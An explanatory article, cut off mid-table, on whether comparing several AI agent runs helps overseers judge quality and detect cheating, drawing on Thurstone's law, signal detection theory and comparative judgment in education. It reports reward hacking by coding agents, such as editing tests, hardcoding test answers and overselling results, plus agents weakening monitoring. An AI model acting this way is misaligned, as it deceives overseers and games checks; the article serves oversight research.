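# Comparing agent runs instead of grading each one alone: does it make oversight more reliable?

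## What does it mean to judge an agent's runs by comparison?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a web browser and reading their output. One complete attempt at a task is a run, or rollout. During or after the run, an overseer has to decide how good the work was and whether the agent behaved acceptably. The overseer may be a person or another language model, called an AI judge (or, in much of the literature, an "LLM judge", for large language model).

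An overseer makes absolute judgments when scoring or classifying each run without seeing any other, and comparative judgments when judging several runs against one another. The two methods can lead to different verdicts on the same runs. The practical question is whether comparison makes overseers better at their work, above all at noticing when an agent has cheated.

### Long records, and too many of them

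The record of a run is called its trajectory. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies of such records and lists what logging tools capture: the inputs and results of each operation, any plans or reasoning the model wrote out, messages between agents, timestamps and costs, and in some systems the permissions that covered an action. Few tools capture all of this, but the steps before the final message matter, because an agent can report that all tests pass whether it fixed the code or changed the tests to make them pass.

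A transcript of a single agent run can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, according to Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for reading transcripts. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested agents on standard benchmarks and collected 21,730 runs with more than 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 tokens a run, roughly the length of a novel. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring system had gone through tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff. A person who read one run every ten minutes for a working year of 1,800 hours would finish fewer than 11,000.

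Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They expect the volume of AI output to exceed what humans can review long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

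Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable under these conditions. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and co-authors defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A method can help with one of these problems without helping with the other. Comparing runs doesn't obviously save human attention, since eight runs take longer to read than one, so its value would have to come from improving the supervisor's judgment.

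Most proposals give the judge help. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes critique, in which a model points out flaws in a solution; debate, in which two models argue before a judge; and prover-verifier games, in which a strong model must write solutions that a weaker, trusted one can check. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about AI assistants for human fact-checkers, Bridgers (2024) warned that an assistant may raise raters' average accuracy but still leave them less accurate than they would be alone whenever the assistant is wrong. There is little evidence about agents in particular. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the case for debate as mainly theoretical, although Recchia and colleagues point to early experiments in which debate improved judges' accuracy. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

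### Reward hacking

In this setting, overseers worry most about reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Children do something like it. In an example from Bridgers, a parent wants nothing left on the floor and comes back to find every toy piled on the bed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces the problem to the use of proxies. Developers want working code, but they can more easily measure whether the code passes its unit tests, which are small programs that feed it known inputs and check the outputs.

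In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In one example, the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test requires that 7 not be prime. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks in one version drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a version made of short self-contained puzzles. Some agents edited the test file. Others left it untouched and added a line such as "if the input is 7, answer no", or returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

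Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that once agents write more code than any developer can review, oversight depends almost entirely on the test suite. One "compiler" in their experiments was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. Newer models still take such shortcuts. Rogero cites a review by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out.

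### Eight runs of one task

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. A repository contains a function that misreads some dates. It has ten unit tests, of which six pass at the start. An agent receives the instruction to fix the function, with freedom to edit any file, and a developer collects eight runs. (Some training methods, GRPO among them, sample runs in groups like this one.)

| Run | Tests passed at the end | What the agent did |
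|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | Found the bug and fixed it cleanly |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | Fixed the bug with clumsy code |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | Fixed the common case and reported the two remaining failures |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | Rewrote the failing tests so that they expect the wrong dates |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | Misunderstood the bug and repaired a small part of it |
| 6 | 9 of 10 | Fixed the bug, but too slowly for one test's time limit |
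| 7 | 10 of 10 | Added code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers |
| 8 | 4 of 10 | Broke working code, gave up and admitted it |

Runs 4 and 7 cheat, but they can't be distinguished from runs 1 and 2 by test count alone, and their counts are above the group's average of 8.5.

### What the overseer sees and what the overseer answers

The most common format for absolute judgment is scoring, also called pointwise scoring. In a typical prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge reads one response, writes out its reasoning and gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Run 2 might get a 7.

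A yes/no flag also applies to one run, but it records conduct. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes applying a system of this kind to 8,600 real coding sessions. An AI judge followed a written rubric and recorded whether a given behaviour was present, whether the verdict was a "tough call", and whether the case was severe. In the public part of the data, it found severe weakening of review or monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling of results in 1.8%.

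The simplest comparison is a choice between two runs. Eight runs make 28 possible pairs. With larger sets, the overseer can rank all the runs or just name the best, as in the best-of-four test that *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses for AI judges. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave AI judges clusters of up to ten runs and asked them to pick out the cheating ones as anomalies. They modelled this set-up on the groups of runs in GRPO training. An overseer given the eight date-fixing runs in this format should answer "4 and 7".

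Judging by comparison can change what overseers see or what question they answer. An overseer can read several runs together and still give each its own score or flag. An overseer can also judge a single run against a reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes scoring a response relative to a reference answer, and the equivalent for agents is a reference run whose quality or conduct the overseer already knows. When an experiment finds that comparison helps, the gain could therefore come from the extra context or from the different question.

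### Ranking, detection and certification

Overseers also have different jobs. One may have to rank runs by quality, another to detect runs in which the agent misbehaved, and another to certify that a run meets a fixed standard. Doing one of these jobs well is weak evidence that an overseer can do another.

A run's position in a ranking doesn't reveal whether it cheated. An overseer who goes by test results puts runs 4 and 7 level with the best. One who reads the code ranks them lower, perhaps just above run 8, the worst run, which was honest but left the repository worse than before. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar problem in a real search for cheats. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, first looked at anomalously high scorers among runs by OpenAI's o3, because successful cheating raises scores. That turned up cheats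 in three families of tasks. When staff then read every run in those families, they found far more, because many attempts at cheating had failed and earned no unusual score. On another set of tasks, where many scores were simply pass or fail, high scores gave no clue, and METR had an AI monitor read the runs instead.

Measurements of misconduct can also pick up poor work. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by how much worse an agent's program does on hidden tests than on visible ones. Their hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. The memorising compiler does badly on them, but so would a program from an agent that tried honestly and failed to make the features work together. The gap is therefore informative about quality, but using it to count cheats would include honest failures.

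An overseer can also detect a bad run without identifying what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues observe that most oversight experiments check whether a judge correctly rejects a flawed solution, but few check whether the judge found the actual flaw. One of their tests uses only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program while misidentifying its errors. An overseer who flags run 4 for untidy formatting is right only by luck, so there is no reason to expect them to be right on the next task.

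Certification needs a standard from outside the group, for example "reads every date correctly, within the time limits, with the original tests intact". Runs 1 and 2 meet it. A ranking always has a top, whether or not the top run is fit to use. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) draws a similar line for AI judges: pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences, while rubric-based grading and other uses that need calibrated absolute judgments call for pointwise scores. (Preferences collected this way can train a reward model, which then scores outputs during training.)

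An experiment in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) incidentally shows one judge ranking answers well but deciding less reliably which ones pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists for which the correct marks were known. Its totals on the 180 usable answers correlated with the correct totals at 0.92, so it put the answers in nearly the right order. But it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing, while denying credit for only 0.1% of those that were present. With a pass mark of six points, one in ten pass/fail decisions was wrong. Zhu argues that anyone who wants to use a judge to decide what passes must know its rates of false acceptance and false rejection, which can only be measured on cases with known answers.

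### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgments agree, while validity is the extent to which judgments track what they are meant to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, which is perfectly consistent but does not measure the temperature. They tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims overreached their evidence. A good judge should ignore edits that change only a claim's wording and react to edits that change how far the claim goes. At settings where the judges held steady on 94.5% of the wording edits, they reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that changed how far the claim went.

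Agreement between judges is easy to measure, but it can't replace accuracy because judges can agree and still be wrong. Deshpande and colleagues report both. Their three best judges agreed with one another 90.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). But no model scored above 63% on detection, using a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. The judges shared some habits, such as often treating a user's acceptance of the agent's solution as proof that nothing was wrong.

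Sometimes an evaluation goes wrong because it asks the judge the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of several AI agents working together, in which an AI judge looked for false assertions. The scoring counted any statement that contradicted the facts, so it penalized agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the same way, so better judges would not have helped.

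A panel of different models doesn't guarantee independent opinions either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share mistakes, more so when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that the similarity grows with capability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Judging agent runs is a different task from forecasting or answering exam questions, so the exact figures may not carry over. But if one AI judge mistakes the stored answers in run 7 for ordinary input handling, the others may well do the same, and the panel will then pass run 7 unanimously.

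## Why might comparing be easier than scoring?

A judge who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may prefer a different one each time. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure perceived quality. The more often people choose one item over another, the further apart his model places the two on a scale. The model can also be used to calculate when comparison should help an overseer and when it should make no difference.

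### Thurstone's law

Thurstone supposed that an observer's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. When the observer compares items A and B, the one that makes the better impression at that moment wins. In his notation, A wins when the difference between the two impressions, a − b, is positive.

In the date-fixing example, run 2 is the clumsy but complete fix and run 3 is the honest partial one. Suppose an overseer's typical impression is 7 out of 10 for run 2 and 6 for run 3, and each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1. Run 2 will usually win the comparison, but run 3 will win if the overseer's impressions happen to be 6.2 for run 2 and 6.5 for run 3.

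The law works backwards, from the results of many such comparisons to the distance between the items:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical impressions of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those impressions, and r is the correlation between the impressions when the observer forms both in the same judgment. x₁₂ is the observed share of comparisons that item 1 wins, converted into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 76% becomes about 0.71 and 84% becomes about 1.

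Thurstone described five cases of the law, with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the two impressions vary independently (r = 0) and by the same amount, which serves as the unit of measurement. The law then reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂. The factor is the square root of 2, and it appears because the difference between two independent impressions varies more than either impression alone. Turned round, the formula predicts how often item 1 will win:

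P(1 beats 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Runs 2 and 3 are one unit apart, so run 2 should win Φ(0.71), or 76%, of comparisons.

Thurstone thought Case V was good enough for "rather coarse scaling" but warned against assuming equal variation without testing it. Agent runs could easily break that assumption, because a short, clean fix probably makes much the same impression on every reading, while the impression from a sprawling run depends on which parts the reader happens to notice.

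### The Bradley–Terry formula

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model with a simpler curve:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Two items with equal scores each win half their comparisons. An item one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and an item two points ahead wins 88%. After rescaling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from Thurstone's. It is easier to compute with, which helps explain why developers also use it to train reward models on preferences.

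Both formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every run's score changes none of the predictions. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) therefore have to fix the scale by convention, and they make the scores add up to zero. These scores can show that run 1 is well ahead of run 5, but not whether either run is acceptable.

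The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to larger sets. The chance that a judge picks a given run as the best is e raised to that run's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the runs. A run that scores two points above seven equal rivals should come first about 51% of the time, although it would beat any one of them 88% of the time. Shah and colleagues add that the choice itself gets noisier as the set grows, because people can hold only so much in mind, and they cite advice to offer no more than seven options. That advice is for human judges, and language models have different limits, but eight long trajectories could strain those too.

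### What cancels in a comparison

The most common argument for comparison is that it removes errors that affect both items equally. Write the score that an overseer gives a run as a sum:

score = quality + leniency + task difficulty + noise

Leniency is how generous this overseer is in general. The difficulty term is the amount by which the task itself pushes every run's score up or down. Noise is whatever varies from one reading to the next. If one overseer judges two runs of one task, and is equally lenient towards both, the difference between the scores is

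score₁ − score₂ = (quality₁ − quality₂) + (noise₁ − noise₂)

When one overseer compares two runs of the same task, the overseer's leniency and the task's difficulty affect both runs equally, so they don't change the order. Suppose run 2 deserves a 7 and run 3 a 6, and there is no noise. A lenient overseer who adds a point to every score gives them 8 and 7, and a strict one who subtracts a point gives them 6 and 5, so both get the order right. But if the strict overseer scores run 2 and the lenient one scores run 3, the scores are 6 and 7, and the worse run ranks higher.

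Thurstone made the same point about mood. An observer who looks at two specimens "in a mood slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" will overrate both, so the two impressions are positively correlated (r > 0) and the difference between them varies less. If half of the variance in each impression comes from a shared mood (r = 0.5), run 2 beats run 3 in 84% of comparisons instead of 76%.

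Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which seeing one unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone. This contrast effect makes r negative, and at r = −0.5 the same one-unit gap would produce only 72% wins. He expected the effect to be strong for simple stimuli, such as weights or shades of grey, and slight for complex ones, such as handwriting, so he felt safe setting r to zero for complex specimens. Agent runs are complex too, but extending his assumption to them is an argument by analogy.

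Comparing runs doesn't cancel the noise in the two readings or the overseer's preferences for particular features. For example, an overseer who is too impressed by long explanations will still favour the run with the longer explanation. The error due to the task cancels only when both runs are of the same task, so it remains when a run of an easy task is compared with a run of a hard one.

Comparing two runs cancels out the grader's leniency, but it also removes information about how good the runs are overall. A one-point gap looks the same whether the runs deserve 7 and 6 or 3 and 2. The gap is enough to rank the runs, but not to certify that either is good enough.

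### Detecting one bad run

Picking the better of two runs is a ranking task, in which a judge compares impressions of quality. We can model detecting cheating the same way, with impressions of suspicion instead. Psychologists handle such problems with signal detection theory, which applies wherever an observer must distinguish two kinds of case using imperfect evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list examples from lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

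In the standard model, an observer finds every run suspicious to some degree. Cheating runs seem more suspicious on average, but the two distributions overlap because an honest run may contain odd-looking code and a cheat may be well hidden. The observer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of run apart, and one with a d′ of 1 can do so only partly, because the overlap is still large.

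An overseer who flags runs one at a time also needs a criterion, the level of suspicion above which a run gets a flag. Suppose that half the runs are cheats and that the criterion lies midway between the two averages, favouring neither answer. When d′ = 1, each average is half a standard deviation from the criterion, so the overseer flags Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the cheats and wrongly flags 31% of the clean runs. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a handout for research students, gives overall accuracy as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H is the rate of correct flags and F the rate of false ones. Accuracy here is therefore 69%, and in general an unbiased overseer who judges runs one at a time has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2).

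When the overseer sees one clean run and one cheating run together and has to say which is the cheat, the overseer picks the one that looks more suspicious. On average, the cheating run looks more suspicious by d′, and the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, as in Thurstone's Case V. The overseer is therefore right with probability Φ(d′/√2), which at d′ = 1 is Φ(0.71), or 76%.

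The overseer is equally good at detecting cheating in both tasks. The seven extra points in the second come from seeing two runs and knowing that exactly one is bad. Suppose the overseer flags the same two runs separately. Both flags are right in 48% of cases, and both are wrong in 10%. In the remaining 43% (the figures are rounded), the overseer flags both runs or neither, which can't be correct if exactly one run is the cheat. With only yes/no flags, the overseer has to settle these ties by tossing a coin, which brings overall accuracy back to 69%. An overseer who compares how suspicious the two runs are can resolve many of those ties correctly.

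The advantage disappears without the guarantee. If each run may or may not be a cheat, independently of the other, then in this model the second run contains no information about the first. The overseer has to go back to judging each run against a criterion, and will again judge 69% of the runs correctly. Groups of real runs have no such guarantee, and many contain no cheats or only cheats.

With one cheat among eight runs and d′ still equal to 1, an overseer who names the most suspicious run will be right about 39% of the time, compared with 76% for a pair. But the chance of guessing correctly also falls, from one in two to one in eight. Raw accuracy figures from pairs, larger groups and single flags are therefore not comparable.

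### Would two separate scores do as well?

A sceptic could object that the calculation tests comparison against a needlessly crude kind of absolute judgment, since an overseer doesn't have to reduce each run to yes or no. The overseer could instead rate each run's suspiciousness on a fine scale, without seeing the other, and a computer could pick the run with the higher rating. If the overseer's standard stays the same and the ratings record the impressions faithfully, the computer has the same two impressions that a direct comparison would use, so it will pick out the cheat 76% of the time.

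Researchers who collect ratings can plot the rate of correct flags against the rate of false flags for every possible criterion, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Stanislaw and Todorov state that the area under this curve should equal the proportion of correct choices in a two-item comparison. If a judge flags single runs with 69% accuracy but picks the cheat out of a pair with 76% accuracy, that difference is what theory predicts if the judge's ability is the same in both tasks. The fair baseline for the pairwise figure is therefore the area under the ROC curve from single-run ratings.

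The objection is sound, but it assumes fine-grained ratings and a steady standard. The figures below show how the same overseer performs when those assumptions fail. Each row covers one clean run and one cheating run, with d′ = 1 before any drift, and a coin flip breaks ties.

| How the overseer judges | Finds the cheat |
|---|---|
| Separate yes/no flags | 69% |
| Separate ratings of low, medium or high | 73% |
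| Separate fine ratings, steady standard | 76% |
| Separate fine ratings, standard drifts half as much as the noise | 74% |
| Separate fine ratings, standard drifts as much as the noise | 69% |
| Direct comparison, same noise as in separate readings | 76% |
| Direct comparison, noise variance halved by side-by-side reading | 84% |

Coarse scales lose information, although a three-level scale loses less than half as much as a yes/no flag. A ten-point scale can also be coarse in practice. If a judge gives nearly every run a 7 or an 8, the scale works much like a yes/no flag.

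Direct comparison cancels out drift in the observer's standard, because the observer only has to decide which impression is stronger. In the table, the standard changes at random between readings, and changes as large as the noise eliminate the entire advantage of fine ratings over flags. People's standards do drift in this way. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items over a work shift, usually because their criterion moves and not because they see less well. In 1949 the radiologist L. Henry Garland drew attention to colleagues who classified the same X-ray differently, and later research traced these disagreements partly to different criteria.

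The benefit of comparing is less clear when the judge is an AI. One model with a fixed prompt may be far too lenient, but if it is equally lenient every time, subtracting one run's score from another's removes the leniency as well as a comparison would. Comparing helps more when the scores come from several models, prompt versions or human reviewers.

Comparison beats good, steady scoring only in the last row, where seeing two runs together makes the overseer's impressions less noisy. For instance, a difference between two versions of a function might draw attention to a line the overseer would have skimmed. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, because the mathematics can't establish it.

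### When comparing beats scoring

One argument seems to rule out any advantage for comparisons. A score out of 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison has two possible results, or one bit of information. Anyone with the scores can turn them into comparisons by checking which is higher. Under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no processing of data can add information about the thing measured, so this conversion can't add any.

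Shah and colleagues point out that this argument wrongly assumes people compare items by privately scoring each one and then subtracting. They tested the assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them to give numbers or make comparisons. In one task, workers either estimated the ages of people in photographs or picked the older of two people. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting ties as half an error, and measured how often each method went wrong.

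| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
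| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks and was faster in all seven. Part of the time saved probably comes from workers giving one answer per pair instead of one per item. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers, which measures reliability, not validity.

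These results bear directly on the last row of the earlier table. Each worker scored both items in a converted pair, one straight after the other, so any steady leniency cancelled out. Some of the remaining difference may come from rounding, since a worker who rounds ages to the nearest five will produce ties. But rounding does not easily explain an 11-point gap for circles, and people seem to perceive some differences better when they see both items at once.

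The large gaps are for circles and piano notes, which people judge by perception. The gap was only two points for spelling mistakes, which readers have to find one by one. Looking for a cheat in a long trajectory seems more like proofreading than judging circles, so comparison may help less there. But the paragraphs in the spelling task were different texts, whereas eight attempts to fix one function overlap heavily, so an edited test file could stand out against seven untouched ones.

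*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses six of these experiments and supports the view that people don't compare by subtracting scores. Direct comparisons followed a different pattern from scores converted into comparisons, and the evidence for a difference was stronger in the more subjective tasks (ages, search results and taglines). A different pattern isn't necessarily more accurate, and taglines were the only task in which comparing did slightly worse than scoring.

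A comparison records only which run is better, so it has to be less noisy than scoring to make up for the lost information. A standard calculation shows that when two runs are close in quality, the verdict "A is better" contains 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the gap that the measured difference would contain. So if an overseer reads the same pairs either way, comparing gives a better estimate of the gap only if it cuts the noise variance by more than about 36%. When the runs are far apart, the verdict is almost certain in advance, so it contains even less information about the size of the gap.

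Shah and colleagues analyse the general case, in which judges make n judgments in total about d items. If judges score the items, the average squared error per item is σ²d/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. If they compare the items in pairs, the error is also proportional to d/n, but the constant depends on the noise in comparisons and on how widely the items vary in quality. The choice between the methods therefore depends on the noise and the range of quality, not on the number of judgments or items.

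Their theory doesn't establish the noise levels at which comparing becomes better than scoring. In an earlier draft with explicit constants, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues could guarantee that comparing was better only if its noise variance was less than one-eightieth that of scoring, even under the most favourable conditions. The guarantee for scoring was looser still. The bounds don't settle which method is better in the huge range between the two guarantees, and any practical case is likely to fall inside it.

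They also tried the whole procedure on three of the tasks, combining the answers of five workers at a time and repeating this 100 times with different workers. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), while scores were very slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons ordered the items more accurately on all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. The values were 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling, 0.55 against 0.09 for distances and 0.51 against 0.30 for notes.

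The distance result needs some caution. Shah and colleagues reported a 46% error for scored distances in their 2014 draft and later revised it to 20%, but the combined results are identical in both versions. It is odd that scores that order neighbouring pairs correctly 80% of the time give a nearly random ranking when combined. A few wildly wrong numbers may have distorted the averages. That can't happen with comparisons, because people can only say which distance is longer.

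An overseer who compares runs must choose which ones to pair. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of comparisons, pairing every item with one central item is as good as spreading the comparisons over all possible pairs, up to a constant factor. Comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain is worse, because errors build up along the chain. With eight runs, an overseer could therefore pair one reference run with each of the other seven instead of covering all 28 pairs. The result assumes that all pairs are equally noisy, which may not hold if the reference run is very unlike the others.

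In the draft, they advise measuring the noise before choosing a method, by trying both methods on a few items with known answers and seeing which does better. Overseers of AI agents would need to collect runs whose quality or conduct is already known, and test ranking and detection separately.

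## How reliable has comparative judgment proved when people do it?

Most of the practical evidence comes from education. In the late 1990s Alastair Pollitt, then a research director at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, began to explore Thurstone's method as a way to reduce examiners' personal bias. Examiners read two scripts (students' written answers), say which is better and go on to another pair, without awarding any marks.

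### Turning pairs into a ranking

The organisers collect many such decisions from several examiners and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them to give each script a score, as *Comparative judgement in education research* explains. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, add that each score comes with a standard error, which shows how precisely the comparisons determine it. Many organisers pair scripts at random but make sure that each script appears about equally often.

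Comparing every script with every other quickly becomes impractical as the number of scripts grows. In 2009, researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, had 357 design portfolios to assess. Each recorded seven hours' work in drawings, photographs, video and text, so it resembled an agent's trajectory more closely than an essay does. There were over 60,000 possible pairs. Pollitt addressed this problem with adaptive comparative judgment, in which software uses the results so far to choose the next pair.

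*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how 28 judges used ACJ to compare portfolios in pairs. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95. For the first four rounds, the software ran a Swiss tournament, as in chess, pairing portfolios at random in the first round and then matching those with equal numbers of wins. After that, it estimated Bradley–Terry scores and chose pairs about 0.67 points apart, so that the higher-scoring portfolio should win two times in three. This was close enough for the result to be informative.

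### Scale separation reliability

That figure is the scale separation reliability (SSR), the usual statistic in this field. It estimates how much of the variation among the scores reflects real differences and not error:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, so the SSR was about (9 − 0.45)/9, or 0.95.

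The SSR depends on how much the work varies as well as on how well people judge it. If the portfolios had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 and the same error, the SSR would have been 0.55. Eight attempts to fix one small bug may well differ less than the work of 357 students, so a low SSR for a group of runs doesn't necessarily mean the overseers were careless.

San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 comparative assessments in education. According to Kinnear and colleagues, the number of comparisons per script was the only feature examined that was significantly related to scale separation reliability (SSR). An SSR of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. Because each comparison covers two scripts, ranking eight agent runs would take 40 to 56 comparisons for 0.70 and 104 to 148 for 0.90. Comparing all 28 pairs once gives each run only seven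 comparisons. These figures are a rough guide at best, since the assessments averaged 84 scripts, but they suggest that judging a few pairs once won't produce a reliable ranking.

### High reliability from random judgments

The high reliability figures for adaptive comparison are partly an artefact of the adaptive pairing. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) used simulations in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* to show that this pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random data.

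Suppose every judge decides by tossing a coin. After four rounds, about one script in 16 will by luck have won every time, and one in 16 will have lost every time. The software treats these two groups as far apart and rarely pairs a script from one with a script from the other, although those comparisons are the most likely to expose the mistake. A lucky script that beats another lucky script moves further up the scale. The scores spread out, SD² grows, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

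Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then tested the effect on 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. One panel judged adaptively chosen pairs and another judged random pairs. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, report that the SSR was 0.97 for the adaptive panel and 0.72 for the random one. But the random panel's scores better predicted how the same students did in other English assessments. If the adaptive scores had really been so much more reliable, they should have predicted those results better.

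A more direct check is to have two separate panels rank the same work. Kimbell reports that the developers of the adaptive software did this with International Baccalaureate essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two mathematics studies using the same software, separate rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, with an SSR of around 0.9. A high SSR from adaptive pairing can therefore occur with either close or quite poor agreement between panels.

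The method's defenders accepted the criticism. Two of the software's developers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, found in their own simulations that the inflation was worst in the early rounds and when judges could not discriminate well. They recommended pairing scripts at least 1.5 points apart, where the higher-rated script should win 82% of the time, and not trusting the SSR until at least 15 rounds were complete. Bramley told Kimbell that this was sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging. Rangel-Smith and Lynch argue for keeping it because, with expert judges, it can reach a given level of true reliability about ten rounds sooner. That matters when teachers do the judging. With an AI judge, extra comparisons take only computing time, so random pairing looks like the safer default.

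Kinnear and colleagues view SSR more favourably. They collected 101 sets of comparisons from several disciplines and calculated a second statistic, split-halves reliability, for each. To do this, they randomly divided the judges into two groups, fitted a separate set of scores to each group's decisions, correlated the two sets, and repeated this with new random splits. Split-halves reliability tends to understate reliability because each group provides only half the data. They conclude that SSR is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between judges, but that researchers should require 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. They also find that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, which is fewer than earlier advice recommended.

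### Does comparison help, or do more judgments help?

In a comparative assessment, perhaps a dozen people judge each script and a statistical model removes differences in their standards, whereas in ordinary marking one examiner gives an unadjusted mark. Benton and Gallacher asked how much of comparison's advantage comes from the additional judges and the statistical adjustment.

Benton and Gallacher used the same 150 essays. In an earlier study, 17 examiners had each marked every essay out of 40, and Benton and Gallacher used these marks to create artificial comparisons. For each pair of essays that a judge in the random-pairing study had compared, they looked up one examiner's marks and recorded a win for the essay with the higher mark, breaking ties at random. They then ran the usual model on these comparisons and tested the resulting scores by correlating them with the students' results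 in a school-based part of the English Language course and in English Literature.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with Language | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
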